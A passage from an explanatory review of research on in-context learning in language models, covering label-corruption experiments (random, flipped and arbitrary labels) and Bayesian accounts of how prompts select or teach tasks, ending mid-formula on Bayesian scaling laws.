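# In-context learning as a general learner produced by pretraining

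## What is in-context learning, and how could it be either learning or lookup?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do better at a task because of material in its prompt, without any change to the model itself. For example, a user who wants film reviews sorted into positive and negative can type in a few sorted reviews, add an unsorted one, and the model will usually complete the pattern. Since 2020 researchers have disagreed about whether the model learns the task from the examples, or already learned it during training and uses the examples only to identify which task the user wants.

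A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. The program is a neural network, and its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Pretraining is the long first phase of that training. The network predicts the next token in a passage from a very large collection of text, and the training software compares the prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. As Reynolds and McDonell (2021) pointed out in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, no person has to mark the answers, because the right answer at each step is the next token in the text.

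A model's weights stay fixed after training. The user supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model continues it token by token. A demonstration is an example in the prompt that pairs an input with its output, which is called the label. For example, a prompt might contain four short film reviews, each with a label, followed by a fifth without one: "I laughed the whole time." There are several ways to label the first four.

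| Review | Correct | Random | Flipped | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film. | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| Two hours I want back. | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| The cast is superb. | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| Dull from start to finish. | negative | negative | positive | bar |

Random labels come from a coin toss for each review, and here two of the four happen to be right. Flipped labels swap the two words every time. Arbitrary labels always replace each word with the same unrelated word, so "foo" always goes with praise.

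### How the ability got its name

The term became common with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI presented in 2020. At that time, the usual way to adapt a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which means updating its weights on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the weights fixed and put demonstrations of the task in the prompt. They typically used between 10 and 100, as many as fit in the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. Across their benchmarks, adding demonstrations tended to help larger models more.

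Brown and colleagues described this as meta-learning, which generally means training a system on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. They distinguished two loops. In the outer loop, pretraining slowly changes the weights over an enormous number of texts, some of which happen to contain a small task repeated several times, such as a list of words with their translations. The inner loop, which they called in-context learning, runs within a single prompt and doesn't change the weights.

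Brown and colleagues explained in a footnote that they meant the word "learning" to stay neutral on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training. Later they described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training text contains demonstrations of exactly the same kind as the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill entirely from scratch. They thought that unscrambling words and using invented words were probably near the far end, but that translation could not be, since GPT-3 must have learned French during pretraining. They added that it is not clear what humans learn from scratch either.

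Lampinen (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, uses a wider definition that includes any case in which earlier context makes later text easier to predict. Even handling ordinary grammatical dependencies may then count. The dispute about learning and lookup is mostly about the narrower ability to use demonstrations, and it has continued for some years since GPT-3. Niu, Dutta and colleagues, in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, still describe the mechanism as controversial, with some researchers attributing the ability to memorisation of vast amounts of data and others to a genuine algorithm.

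### Three explanations

Reynolds and McDonell gave an early statement of the lookup view, arguing that demonstrations mostly locate a task the model has already learned. Their example was translation. A handful of sentence pairs cannot teach the vocabulary and grammar of French, so a model that translates well after seeing them must be using knowledge already in its weights. On this account, the four film reviews serve the same purpose as the instruction "sort these by sentiment". The argument is convincing for translation but weaker for a task that four lines could fully convey, such as an invented code for two categories.

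A more graded account treats the prompt as evidence. The model has, in effect, a prior over tasks, meaning a probability for each possible task before any demonstration arrives. Each demonstration raises the probability of the tasks that fit it and lowers the rest. The prediction is an average over all tasks, weighted by these updated probabilities:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task, new input) × P(task | prompt)

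Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. For example, suppose the ordinary labelling of reviews is 999 times as probable as the swapped one before any demonstrations, and that under either labelling one label in ten is wrong. Each flipped demonstration is then nine times as probable under the swapped labelling as under the ordinary one. The probability of the ordinary labelling is 92.5% after two flipped demonstrations, 58% after three and 13% after four. After four, the model should call the cheerful fifth review "negative" with a probability of 79%. The random labels in the table leave the odds at 999 to 1, because the two correct labels cancel out the two wrong ones.

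A network need not carry out this arithmetic explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the word "amortized" for the idea that the model learns the inference rule once, in pretraining, and then reuses it on every prompt. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions on the data, the ideal predictor's belief concentrates on the true type of task exponentially fast as the number of examples grows. How far this account differs from lookup depends on the family of tasks. Inference amounts to careful lookup if the family is a short list, but if the family contains every straight line, a model can fit a line that never occurred in its training, which most people would call learning.

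The boldest explanation is that pretraining has left a learning algorithm in the weights, a procedure that fits a rule to input-output pairs and works even on mappings that were not in the training data. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) mentions two candidates from earlier theoretical work, gradient descent and least-squares regression. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), this inner algorithm may update differently from the outer algorithm that trained the network, and may favour different kinds of solution. The same work points out that a problem can be new to the inner algorithm but, for the outer one, be another instance of a familiar kind.

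Li and colleagues also propose an explanation between lookup and learning, in which the model chains together tasks it can already do. For the arbitrary labels, it would first judge the sentiment of a review and then replace "positive" with "foo". Only the combination of the two steps would be new. Whether to call this lookup or learning is partly a matter of taste, but if the explanation is right, the model should fail on any mapping that no chain of existing tasks can produce.

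### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations predict different answers for the fifth review only when the labels are altered, so a good score on an ordinary benchmark, where the labels are correct, cannot distinguish them.

| Labels in the prompt | Locating a stored task | Inference over known tasks | Running a learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive | positive |
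| Random | positive | positive, as the errors cancel | close to a guess |
| Flipped | positive | positive at first, negative once the examples outweigh the prior | negative |
| Arbitrary | a guess between foo and bar | foo, if the family includes tasks with freely chosen label names | foo |

These are the pure forms of learning and lookup. If the training text contained enough games in which people say the opposite of what they mean, "swapped sentiment" could itself be a stored task, and a model that located it would also answer "negative". A learning algorithm might also start with a strong bias towards the usual meaning of "positive" and need more than four examples to overcome it.

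Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, defined the two sides of this contrast without relying on any theory of the mechanism. In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and labels but ignores which label belongs to which input, so its prediction would be the same if it received the reviews and the labels as separate sets. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the pairs. The flipped prompt contains the same four reviews as the correct prompt, and again two "positive" and two "negative" labels, so a model restricted to task recognition must treat the two prompts alike. Random labels isolate task recognition because the pairing carries no usable information, while arbitrary labels isolate task learning as long as neither the label words nor the rest of the prompt reveals the task. With correct labels, the model can do both at once.

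Pan and colleagues concede that recognition and learning may not be fully separable. A model that handles the labels "foo" and "bar" might be mapping them back to concepts from pretraining, which they allow could count as an advanced form of recognition. So success with arbitrary labels rules out recognition in the narrow sense, but it does not show that the model learned the difference between praise and complaint from four lines, and it almost certainly did not.

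Some apparent disagreement in this literature comes from differences in scoring. When the example labels are random, researchers count the true sentiment as the right answer. When the labels are flipped, conventions differ. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) kept the true labels in the test set, so a model that follows the flip perfectly scores 0%. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) flipped the test labels too, so the same behaviour would score 100%.

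Whether in-context learning counts as learning also depends on how "learning" is defined. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that random labels did little harm to the performance of the models it tested, and it distinguished two senses of the word. In the strict sense, a model learns only if it captures the link between inputs and labels in the demonstrations. In the broad sense, it also learns if it predicts better by adapting to the kind of input, the set of labels and the format. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used a definition from computational learning theory, under which a learner has learned a task if its error very probably stays below a set bound, even on inputs from a different distribution than the examples. In-context learning can satisfy this definition in theory. But in the paper's experiments, which used four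 models from 2023 and 2024 and tasks such as deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros, accuracy fell as the test inputs moved away from the demonstrations.

### General over which problems?

In the correctly labelled prompt, all the positive reviews have four words and all the negative ones have five. The fifth review has five words, so a rule based on length makes it negative, while a rule based on sentiment makes it positive. The four demonstrations fit both rules equally well, so every learner has to supply its own preference between them.

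The no free lunch theorems make this precise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) recount the best-known version, by David Wolpert, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. It states that every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right, averaged over all possible two-class problems. For each way of labelling all the world's reviews that agrees with the four demonstrations and makes the fifth review positive, there is another that differs only in making the fifth negative. Any answer the learner gives is therefore wrong for half of these labellings.

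The theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies this assumption as the problem, because it means that past examples never carry evidence about new ones. Nearly all possible labellings are patternless, since at most one string of bits in every 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Real data compress far better, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that different fields share enough simple structure for one learner to do well in many of them. To test this, they rearranged tabular data, including data on airline delays, into images and found that networks designed for computer vision still generalised on them.

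A claim that pretraining produces a general learner has to specify the range of tasks it covers. *From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes success on new prompts from success on new tasks. Only success on new tasks is relevant to the claim, and the training objective does not guarantee it. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) considers a model trained on a fixed number of tasks. The best strategy for that training is to treat every new context as one of those tasks, or as a weighted mixture of the plausible ones. Lookup is therefore optimal, and the training does not strictly reward solving unseen tasks.

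### The bitter lesson

The question also matters for a wider argument about how to build AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built in their own understanding of the problem. This helped for a while, but progress stalled, and search and learning at large scale overtook their methods. Sutton advised building in only the methods that can discover structure, not the discoveries people have already made. A learning algorithm that emerged from pretraining would fit that advice unusually well, since computation would have produced the learner as well as what it learned. A model that only retrieves tasks people had already written down would rely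 much more on stored human knowledge, although what Sutton's claim implies for language models is disputed.

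## Do the labels in the examples matter?

In a prompt of labeled film reviews, only the pairing of reviews with labels shows which rule the user has in mind. If a model learns its task from these examples, wrong labels should ruin its answers. In 2022 researchers found that random labels did surprisingly little damage, and researchers have since run experiments to investigate why this happens and in which models.

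### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to the 175 billion of GPT-3. They used each one in two ways, so they count 12 models. In the direct method, the model reads the new input and assigns a probability to each label. In the channel method, the model reads each candidate label in turn, and the researchers choose the label that makes the input text most probable. The tests covered 26 datasets, 16 for classification tasks such as detecting hate speech and ten for multiple-choice tasks. To limit costs, the researchers ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets.

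The researchers put 16 demonstrations in each prompt, with labels that were either all correct or all drawn at random from the task's label set. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The researchers then damaged other parts of the demonstrations, testing mostly GPT-J, which has six billion weights, and MetaICL, a small model with extra training on many tasks in demonstration format.

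| Further change, with the labels already random | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the inputs with unrelated sentences from news text | 3–16 points lower in three of four combinations of model and method |
| Replace the labels with random English words | 5–16 points lower with the direct method, 0–2 with the channel method |
| Leave out the labels, or leave out the inputs | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

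So the demonstrations helped mainly by showing the model what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how the two were laid out. MetaICL relied most on the layout. With the direct method, it kept 95% of its gain on classification when the demonstrations were random sentences with random labels.

Min and colleagues inferred that a model may ignore the task its demonstrations define and rely on pretraining instead. They added that in-context learning might therefore fail on any task whose mapping from inputs to labels the model had not already learned. That claim goes far beyond the measured drop of a few points.

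### Differences between tasks

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that an average over many datasets hides the ones where labels matter a lot. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 percentage points depending on whether the labels were all correct or all incorrect.

To measure the effect, they varied the share of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the results:

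accuracy = a + b × (percentage of labels that are correct)

They called the slope b the sensitivity. Across 17 classification datasets it averaged 0.309, so every ten-point fall in the share of correct labels cost about three points of accuracy. The slope for individual datasets ran from slightly below zero to 0.815. A second measure gives the share of the benefit from demonstrations that disappears when the labels are random:

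(score with correct labels − score with random labels) ÷ (score with correct labels − score with no demonstrations)

For example, if a model scores 60% with no demonstrations, 80% with correct ones and 75% with randomly labelled ones, the ratio is 0.25.

Low sensitivity to the labels often reflected poor performance on the task. Where the slope was under 0.1, the models struggled even with correct labels, so incorrect labels could not lower their performance much. Min and colleagues report similar cases, noting that three of their models, used with the direct method, were not significantly better than guessing on many datasets.

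Yoo and colleagues also found that the channel method and detailed task descriptions made models less sensitive to wrong labels, while adding demonstrations made them more sensitive. Their measure had a possible flaw, because when most posts in a dataset are harmless, random labels change both how often each label appears and which posts it is attached to, and either change could hurt performance. To check this, they balanced the labels in the demonstrations for five such datasets. The average sensitivity fell but was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX.

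### Why random labels cannot settle the question

These two papers disagree about the size of an effect, but its size cannot show whether a model can learn a mapping, because random labels contain no mapping to learn. The right and wrong labels tend to cancel out, so even a perfectly capable learner will keep relying on its prior knowledge and score well, as will a model that cannot use the labels at all.

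A fall in the score is also ambiguous. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth point out in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) that a capable model might detect that the answers in a prompt are random and imitate them. It would then score badly because it had used the information in the labels.

Flipped labels avoid the problem because they follow a rule, so a capable learner and a model that ignores how inputs are paired with labels should eventually give different answers. For a task with two classes, the two tests differ only in the share of labels flipped. Flipping half of them at random amounts to using random labels, while flipping all of them reverses the rule.

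In a follow-up check, Min and colleagues made every label wrong, which meant flipping every label in the three of their five classification datasets that had only two classes. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations, while GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10%. This is better evidence than the random-label result that labels have little effect, but it comes from two models that were small even in 2022.

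### Flipped and arbitrary labels in larger models

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues ran the flipped-label test on OpenAI and Google models of different sizes, using six two-class tasks and 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50%, the level expected from guessing, means the model was following the flipped labels.

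| Model | Tuned to follow instructions | Accuracy with all demonstrations flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | No | About 50% |
| PaLM, lowest result | No | 31% |
| Flan-PaLM | Yes | Not below 50% |
| text-davinci-002 | Yes | 22.5% |

With correct labels, text-davinci-002 scored 90.3%, so the flipped demonstrations reversed most of its answers. Smaller models' answers hardly changed. Wei and colleagues had reason to be surprised, because a larger model presumably has firmer associations between words and their meanings, which should make its answers harder to reverse.

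They then replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost far more accuracy than large ones. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights stayed near chance, while the version with 540 billion scored well above it. Another test used almost no language. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers, and its label depended on whether a hidden linear formula gave a result above a threshold. After 16 examples per class, the largest version of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, beat guessing by 19 percentage points, and no smaller version beat it by more than 9. It is hard to see what stored task could supply the answer, although the success was modest.

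After instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, the smallest Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 percentage points higher with arbitrary labels than the PaLM model of the same size. But the Flan-PaLM models were worse than the untuned ones at following demonstrations with flipped labels. The tuning examples had used ordinary words as labels, so they probably strengthened the words' usual meanings as well as the tendency to use demonstrations. The worse performance on flipped labels can't be universal, because text-davinci-002 still followed them after OpenAI's own version of instruction tuning.

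### How recognition and learning grow

Pan and colleagues used random labels to track task recognition and arbitrary labels to track task learning. They tested three families of models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets. The arbitrary labels were numbers, letters or symbols. The researchers reassigned them for each prompt because they had found that the models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

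Recognition was already present in the smallest GPT-3 model, which scored about 10 percentage points above chance with eight randomly labelled examples. Neither larger models nor more examples improved much on that. Learning depended more on model size. With arbitrary labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, while large models improved steadily. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. Improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment.

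This helps to explain the 2022 result. Most of the models that Min and colleagues tested were of a size that relied almost entirely on recognition at 16 demonstrations, so correct labels made little difference. It also fits the behaviour of GPT-3 in the table above. The 175-billion-weight model learned arbitrary labels but did no better than chance on flipped ones, and Wei and colleagues found that models almost always did better with arbitrary labels than with flipped ones. Flipped labels are harder because the examples must first override the meaning each label already has.

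Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning is worse when the competition is stronger. They also combined two small models adaptively, and the combination outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

### Departures from an ideal learner

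Kossen and colleagues asked how far in-context learning resembles an ideal learning algorithm, which should use the labels, find the true rule given enough data, and weight every example equally. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using every number of examples that would fit in the prompt.

They also measured the probability each model gave to the right answer, because accuracy can stay the same even when that probability falls a lot, such as from 90% to 60% on a task with two labels. For the largest LLaMA-2 model on a set of film reviews, random labels lowered the average log-probability of the right answer by 0.51, so the probability itself typically fell by about 40%. That model did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. Smaller models almost always did too, on the tasks they could do.

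According to Kossen and colleagues, Min and colleagues missed most of this effect because they looked only at final scores, stopped at 16 demonstrations, tested only one model with more than 20 billion weights, and included tasks on which the models scored close to chance.

To test the models on a task they could not have stored during pretraining, two of the authors collected private messages they had sent each other and asked the models to identify the writer. Every model but one did better than chance, and the larger models did best. The models may well have learned in pretraining how writing styles differ in general, but they could only have learned from the prompt which style went with which name.

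With flipped labels, the models scored better than guessing, but their confidence levelled off lower than with correct labels, and the curves did not suggest that more examples would close the gap. Telling the models about the flip helped only at first. Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples cannot remove the effect of preferences from pretraining, although they could test this only on prompts short enough for their models, and later models accept hundreds of examples. They also disputed Wei and colleagues' claim that small models ignore flipped labels, since their own models with seven billion weights did respond.

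The order of the examples also made a difference. The researchers showed models some correctly labelled examples followed by the same number with flipped labels, or the reverse. An ideal learner would answer the same way in both cases, but the models favoured whichever rule came last. This is a flaw if every example comes from a single fixed task, but less obviously so for a system trained on ordinary text, where the subject often changes and the latest sentences are usually the best guide to the next.

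### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

The size thresholds in these studies come from models that are now several generations old. In 2025, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reported similar tests on seven models with only 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Some were transformers, the usual design for language models, in which each token can draw directly on all earlier ones. Others were state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text, and two combined both designs. On 16 datasets from Min and colleagues, every model's accuracy depended on the share of correct labels, which contradicts the 2022 finding. Adding examples helped when most of the labels were right and hurt when most were wrong.

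All seven also gained from consistently flipped examples. This gain is harder to interpret because the researchers scored answers against the flipped labels and used a prompt with no examples as the baseline. A model given no examples has no information about the flip and should score very badly, so a model would appear to improve even if the flipped examples only disrupted its usual answers.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and reached the opposite conclusion, that a few examples in a prompt cannot make models of this size override the meaning of a label. On film reviews, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights scored 92.5% after eight examples with correct labels and 47.4% after eight with flipped labels. As evidence for its conclusion, the paper reports a "semantic override rate" of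 exactly zero, but this rate counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped counterpart. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

The accuracy figures are more informative. One flipped example lowered the Llama model's accuracy on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the effect was still growing when the experiment stopped. Wei and colleagues used 32 examples for a two-class task. Every prompt in the Llama experiment also opened with an instruction to classify the review by sentiment, which contradicted the flipped examples. The same scores could come from a model partway through switching to the new rule or from one that could never complete the switch. The tasks with more than two classes give Krishna Kumar better support. When the labels of a news-topic task were systematically exchanged, the model gave the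 true label 43.9% of the time and the new one 20.8%, so many of its answers fitted neither rule.

The most recent test uses vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. These models often give the usual answer instead of the one the picture shows. For example, when shown a peacock with three legs, they often say it has two. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 650 ordinary images and 510 counterfactual ones, in which an editing program had changed a fact such as the number of legs, the colour of an animal or the shape of a road sign. Two people checked each image without knowing the intended answer. The demonstrations mixed both kinds of image and, where possible, used each answer equally often, so that a model could not do better by favouring a common answer.

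With 16 demonstrations, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion weights, rose by 27.2 percentage points on the counterfactual images and by 2.9 on the ordinary ones. If the model had learned only the answer format from the demonstrations, both should have risen by similar amounts. Part of the difference could arise because models already do well on ordinary images and have less room to improve. But the version with 32 billion weights started at 86.9% on ordinary images, which left room for improvement, and its accuracy fell by 1.6 points on them while rising by 15.1 on the counterfactual images. Models with around 30 billion weights from five families all improved on the two kinds of image combined, by 9.7 to 30.3 points.

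Wang, Wu and colleagues also repeated the random-label test with simple drawings, shuffling the answers in 32 demonstrations. The largest model's score fell from 81.1% without demonstrations to 57.5%, while the score of the smallest, with two billion weights, barely changed from 63.7%. Smaller language models also tend to be less sensitive to wrong labels.

The counterfactual test is easier than a flip in one respect. Flipped demonstrations contradict the meaning of the label, but "three" is the correct answer for a three-legged peacock, so the demonstrations only have to steer the model away from recalling what peacocks usually look like. To find out whether examples could also improve a weak ability, the researchers asked models to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, a task where recall would not mislead them. Demonstrations did not reliably help, and for some numbers they made the answers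 worse. The researchers concluded that demonstrations can bring out an ability the model already has but do not dependably strengthen a poor one. A large model may therefore depend heavily on correct labels without learning a new mapping from them, because the labels can also determine which of its existing abilities it uses.

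## Is the prompt only locating a task the model already knows?

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) states the lookup view mathematically and explains why training on ordinary text would make a model good at choosing among tasks it already knows.

### Hidden concepts

In their account, each document in the pretraining text comes from a hidden concept, which determines what kind of document it is and how it proceeds. Short biographies, for instance, usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. No document states its concept, but a model that infers it from the opening sentences will predict the rest better, so pretraining rewards the inference. A user who writes that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then types "Marie Curie was", supplies the same sort of clue. The model's prediction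 is again the posterior predictive, with concepts in place of tasks:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Here p(output | concept, prompt) is the probability of an output, such as "Polish", if a given concept is the active one. By Bayes' rule, p(concept | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | concept) × p(concept), where the prior p(concept) is how common the concept is in pretraining. The formula uses an integral instead of a sum because there may be infinitely many concepts.

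Prompts are odd documents by this standard, because biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such join gives the model misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer still becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided that the information each example carries about the concept outweighs the distortion from the joins. Some of that information comes from the inputs, which fits the later finding that random labels often did little harm to performance, since the reviews alone may reveal that the task is about sentiment.

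The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept belongs to it. It also assumes that each concept is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about ten million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small networks on it. The networks became more accurate when prompts contained more examples and when each example was longer. When the researchers trained a network on only one concept, extra examples made no difference. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, so these networks could only identify concepts they had already learned in training.

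### How examples change the odds

Suppose a model assigns a prior of 0.9 to ordinary sentiment and 0.1 to flipped sentiment, and assigns a 95% probability to the correct label under each task. A flipped label then has a probability of 0.95 under the flipped task and 0.05 under the ordinary one, so each flipped example multiplies the odds in favour of the flipped task by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 19 to 9 after one example and 361 to 9 after two.

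| Flipped examples | Probability of the flipped task, prior 0.1 | Prior odds of one in a million | Prior of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.002% | 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.04% | 0 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 12% | 0 |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 71% | 0 |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 98% | 0 |

If the prior odds of the flipped task are one in a million, five examples are enough to make it the more probable task. If the odds were a thousand times lower, only two or three more examples would be needed, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the odds against it. A few examples can therefore overcome a very small prior, though no number of examples can overcome a prior of exactly zero.

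Real models can be much slower to switch. The Llama model in Krishna Kumar's experiment still gave the true label almost half the time after eight flipped examples. A Bayesian learner could behave like this if it gave each label only a 60% chance of being right. Each example would then multiply the odds by just 1.5, and overcoming odds of a million to one would take 35 examples.

### Retrieval and learning

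With only two candidate tasks, inference looks like choosing one of them. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) analysed a richer prior in which each task is a linear function and similar tasks form clusters. Their simplest illustration has two clusters of lines, one with slopes near 1 and the other with slopes near −1.

Each example then changes an ideal predictor's beliefs in two ways. It changes the probability of each cluster, which Lin and Lee call re-weighting, and it moves the centre of each cluster towards the function that fits the examples, which they call shifting. Suppose the true slope is 0.5, the inputs have an average square of 1, and slopes within a cluster vary a tenth as much as the noise the predictor expects in the labels, both measured as variances. After k examples, the centre that started at 1 has moved to

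(1 + 0.1k × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.1k)

This is 0.95 after one example, 0.75 after ten and 0.55 after a hundred. When the clusters are tight, re-weighting is much faster than this, so a short prompt mostly selects a familiar group of tasks. Lin and Lee call this the retrieval mode. In a long prompt, shifting has the larger effect and the prediction depends almost entirely on the examples, which is the learning mode. The predictor applies Bayes' rule the same way in both modes.

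The two modes may also explain a puzzling GPT-3 result. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3's score fell from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. Lin and Lee argue that a few examples can retrieve the wrong task, and that further examples then correct the mistake. They gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of apples with its Korean translation, followed by an English question about bananas. Instead of translating the second question, the model answered it in Korean, writing that bananas are yellow. Xie and colleagues, who saw the same dip in their artificial data, suggested instead that the unfamiliar format of a prompt is distracting at first. Both explanations could be true, and LAMBADA scores alone cannot distinguish between them.

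A test on GPT-4 shows the change of mode more directly. Lin and Lee gave the model examples that followed a biased version of addition, then scored its answers against both ordinary addition and the biased rule.

| Examples in the prompt | Errors, scored as ordinary addition | Errors, scored by the biased rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
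| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

One or two examples of the biased rule made the model better at ordinary addition, but with eight examples it mostly followed the biased rule.

The theory similarly predicts that random labels help while the model is retrieving a task and hurt once it begins to fit the labels themselves. Min and colleagues had used at most 32 examples. Lin and Lee extended the experiment with models that accept longer prompts, and error rates eventually rose, as predicted.

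### Do language models update like Bayesians?

These theories describe an ideal predictor, which a real model might resemble only loosely. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a requirement called the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin. It can predict the next flip directly, or it can first invent 25 more flips and then predict the one after those. The invented flips contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian's prediction after them, averaged over many such inventions, must equal its direct one. A model violates the property if inventing flips shifts its average prediction.

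Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models on coin flips, numbers from a bell curve, and invented patient records that linked a symptom to a disease. With 25 invented flips, most models passed, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100, failures were more frequent. All but one of the models clearly failed on the bell-curve numbers, and both models tested on the patient records also failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

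This rules out exact Bayesian inference, but small errors compound in long continuations. As Falck and colleagues acknowledge, a model that makes an error with probability p at each step makes at least one in m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. At an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They used short continuations and removed outliers for this reason, so the failures on short continuations are the stronger evidence.

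Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of the examples affects predictions when it should not, and measure how much worse this makes the predictions. They measure loss in bits, on a scale where predicting a fair coin flip has a loss of one bit. After 256 observations of a two-symbol sequence, the loss per prediction was only 0.020 bits above the Bayesian reference for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, and 0.011 bits above it for one with 14 billion, once the researchers had mixed a small amount of uniform guessing into the models' probabilities. When the 7-billion-weight model had to continue a linear relationship with two inputs, the gap was larger, at 0.318 bits after 100 examples.

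Accurate predictions after 256 observations are weak evidence of Bayesian inference, because counting how often each symbol has appeared gives almost the same predictions. The comparison is more informative for short sequences, where counting assigns zero probability to any symbol that has not appeared. Chlon and colleagues found that the models were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to simple counting, by the widest margin when there were few observations.

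Coin flips also show where the deviations come from. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested gave heads too high a probability before seeing any flips. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Adding flips to the prompt moved their predictions towards the right value. In one test, the coin's bias changed halfway through from 75% heads to 25%. A Bayesian update that gradually discounts older flips matched the models' predictions better than one that counts all flips equally. If a model discounts old examples but not its prior from pretraining, the total weight of the examples is limited, however many the prompt contains. This might be why confidence levelled off on flipped labels in the experiments by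 Kossen and colleagues.

More recent results do not show steady progress towards the ideal. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 coin flips one at a time. An ideal learner starting with no preference would have estimated the probability of heads as (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2). The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often became overconfident.

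Another way to test the theory is to check whether it predicts how quickly models improve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability of the right answer after n examples:

p = (a^(Kn+1) × r + b^(Kn+1) × s) ÷ (a^(Kn) × r + b^(Kn) × s)

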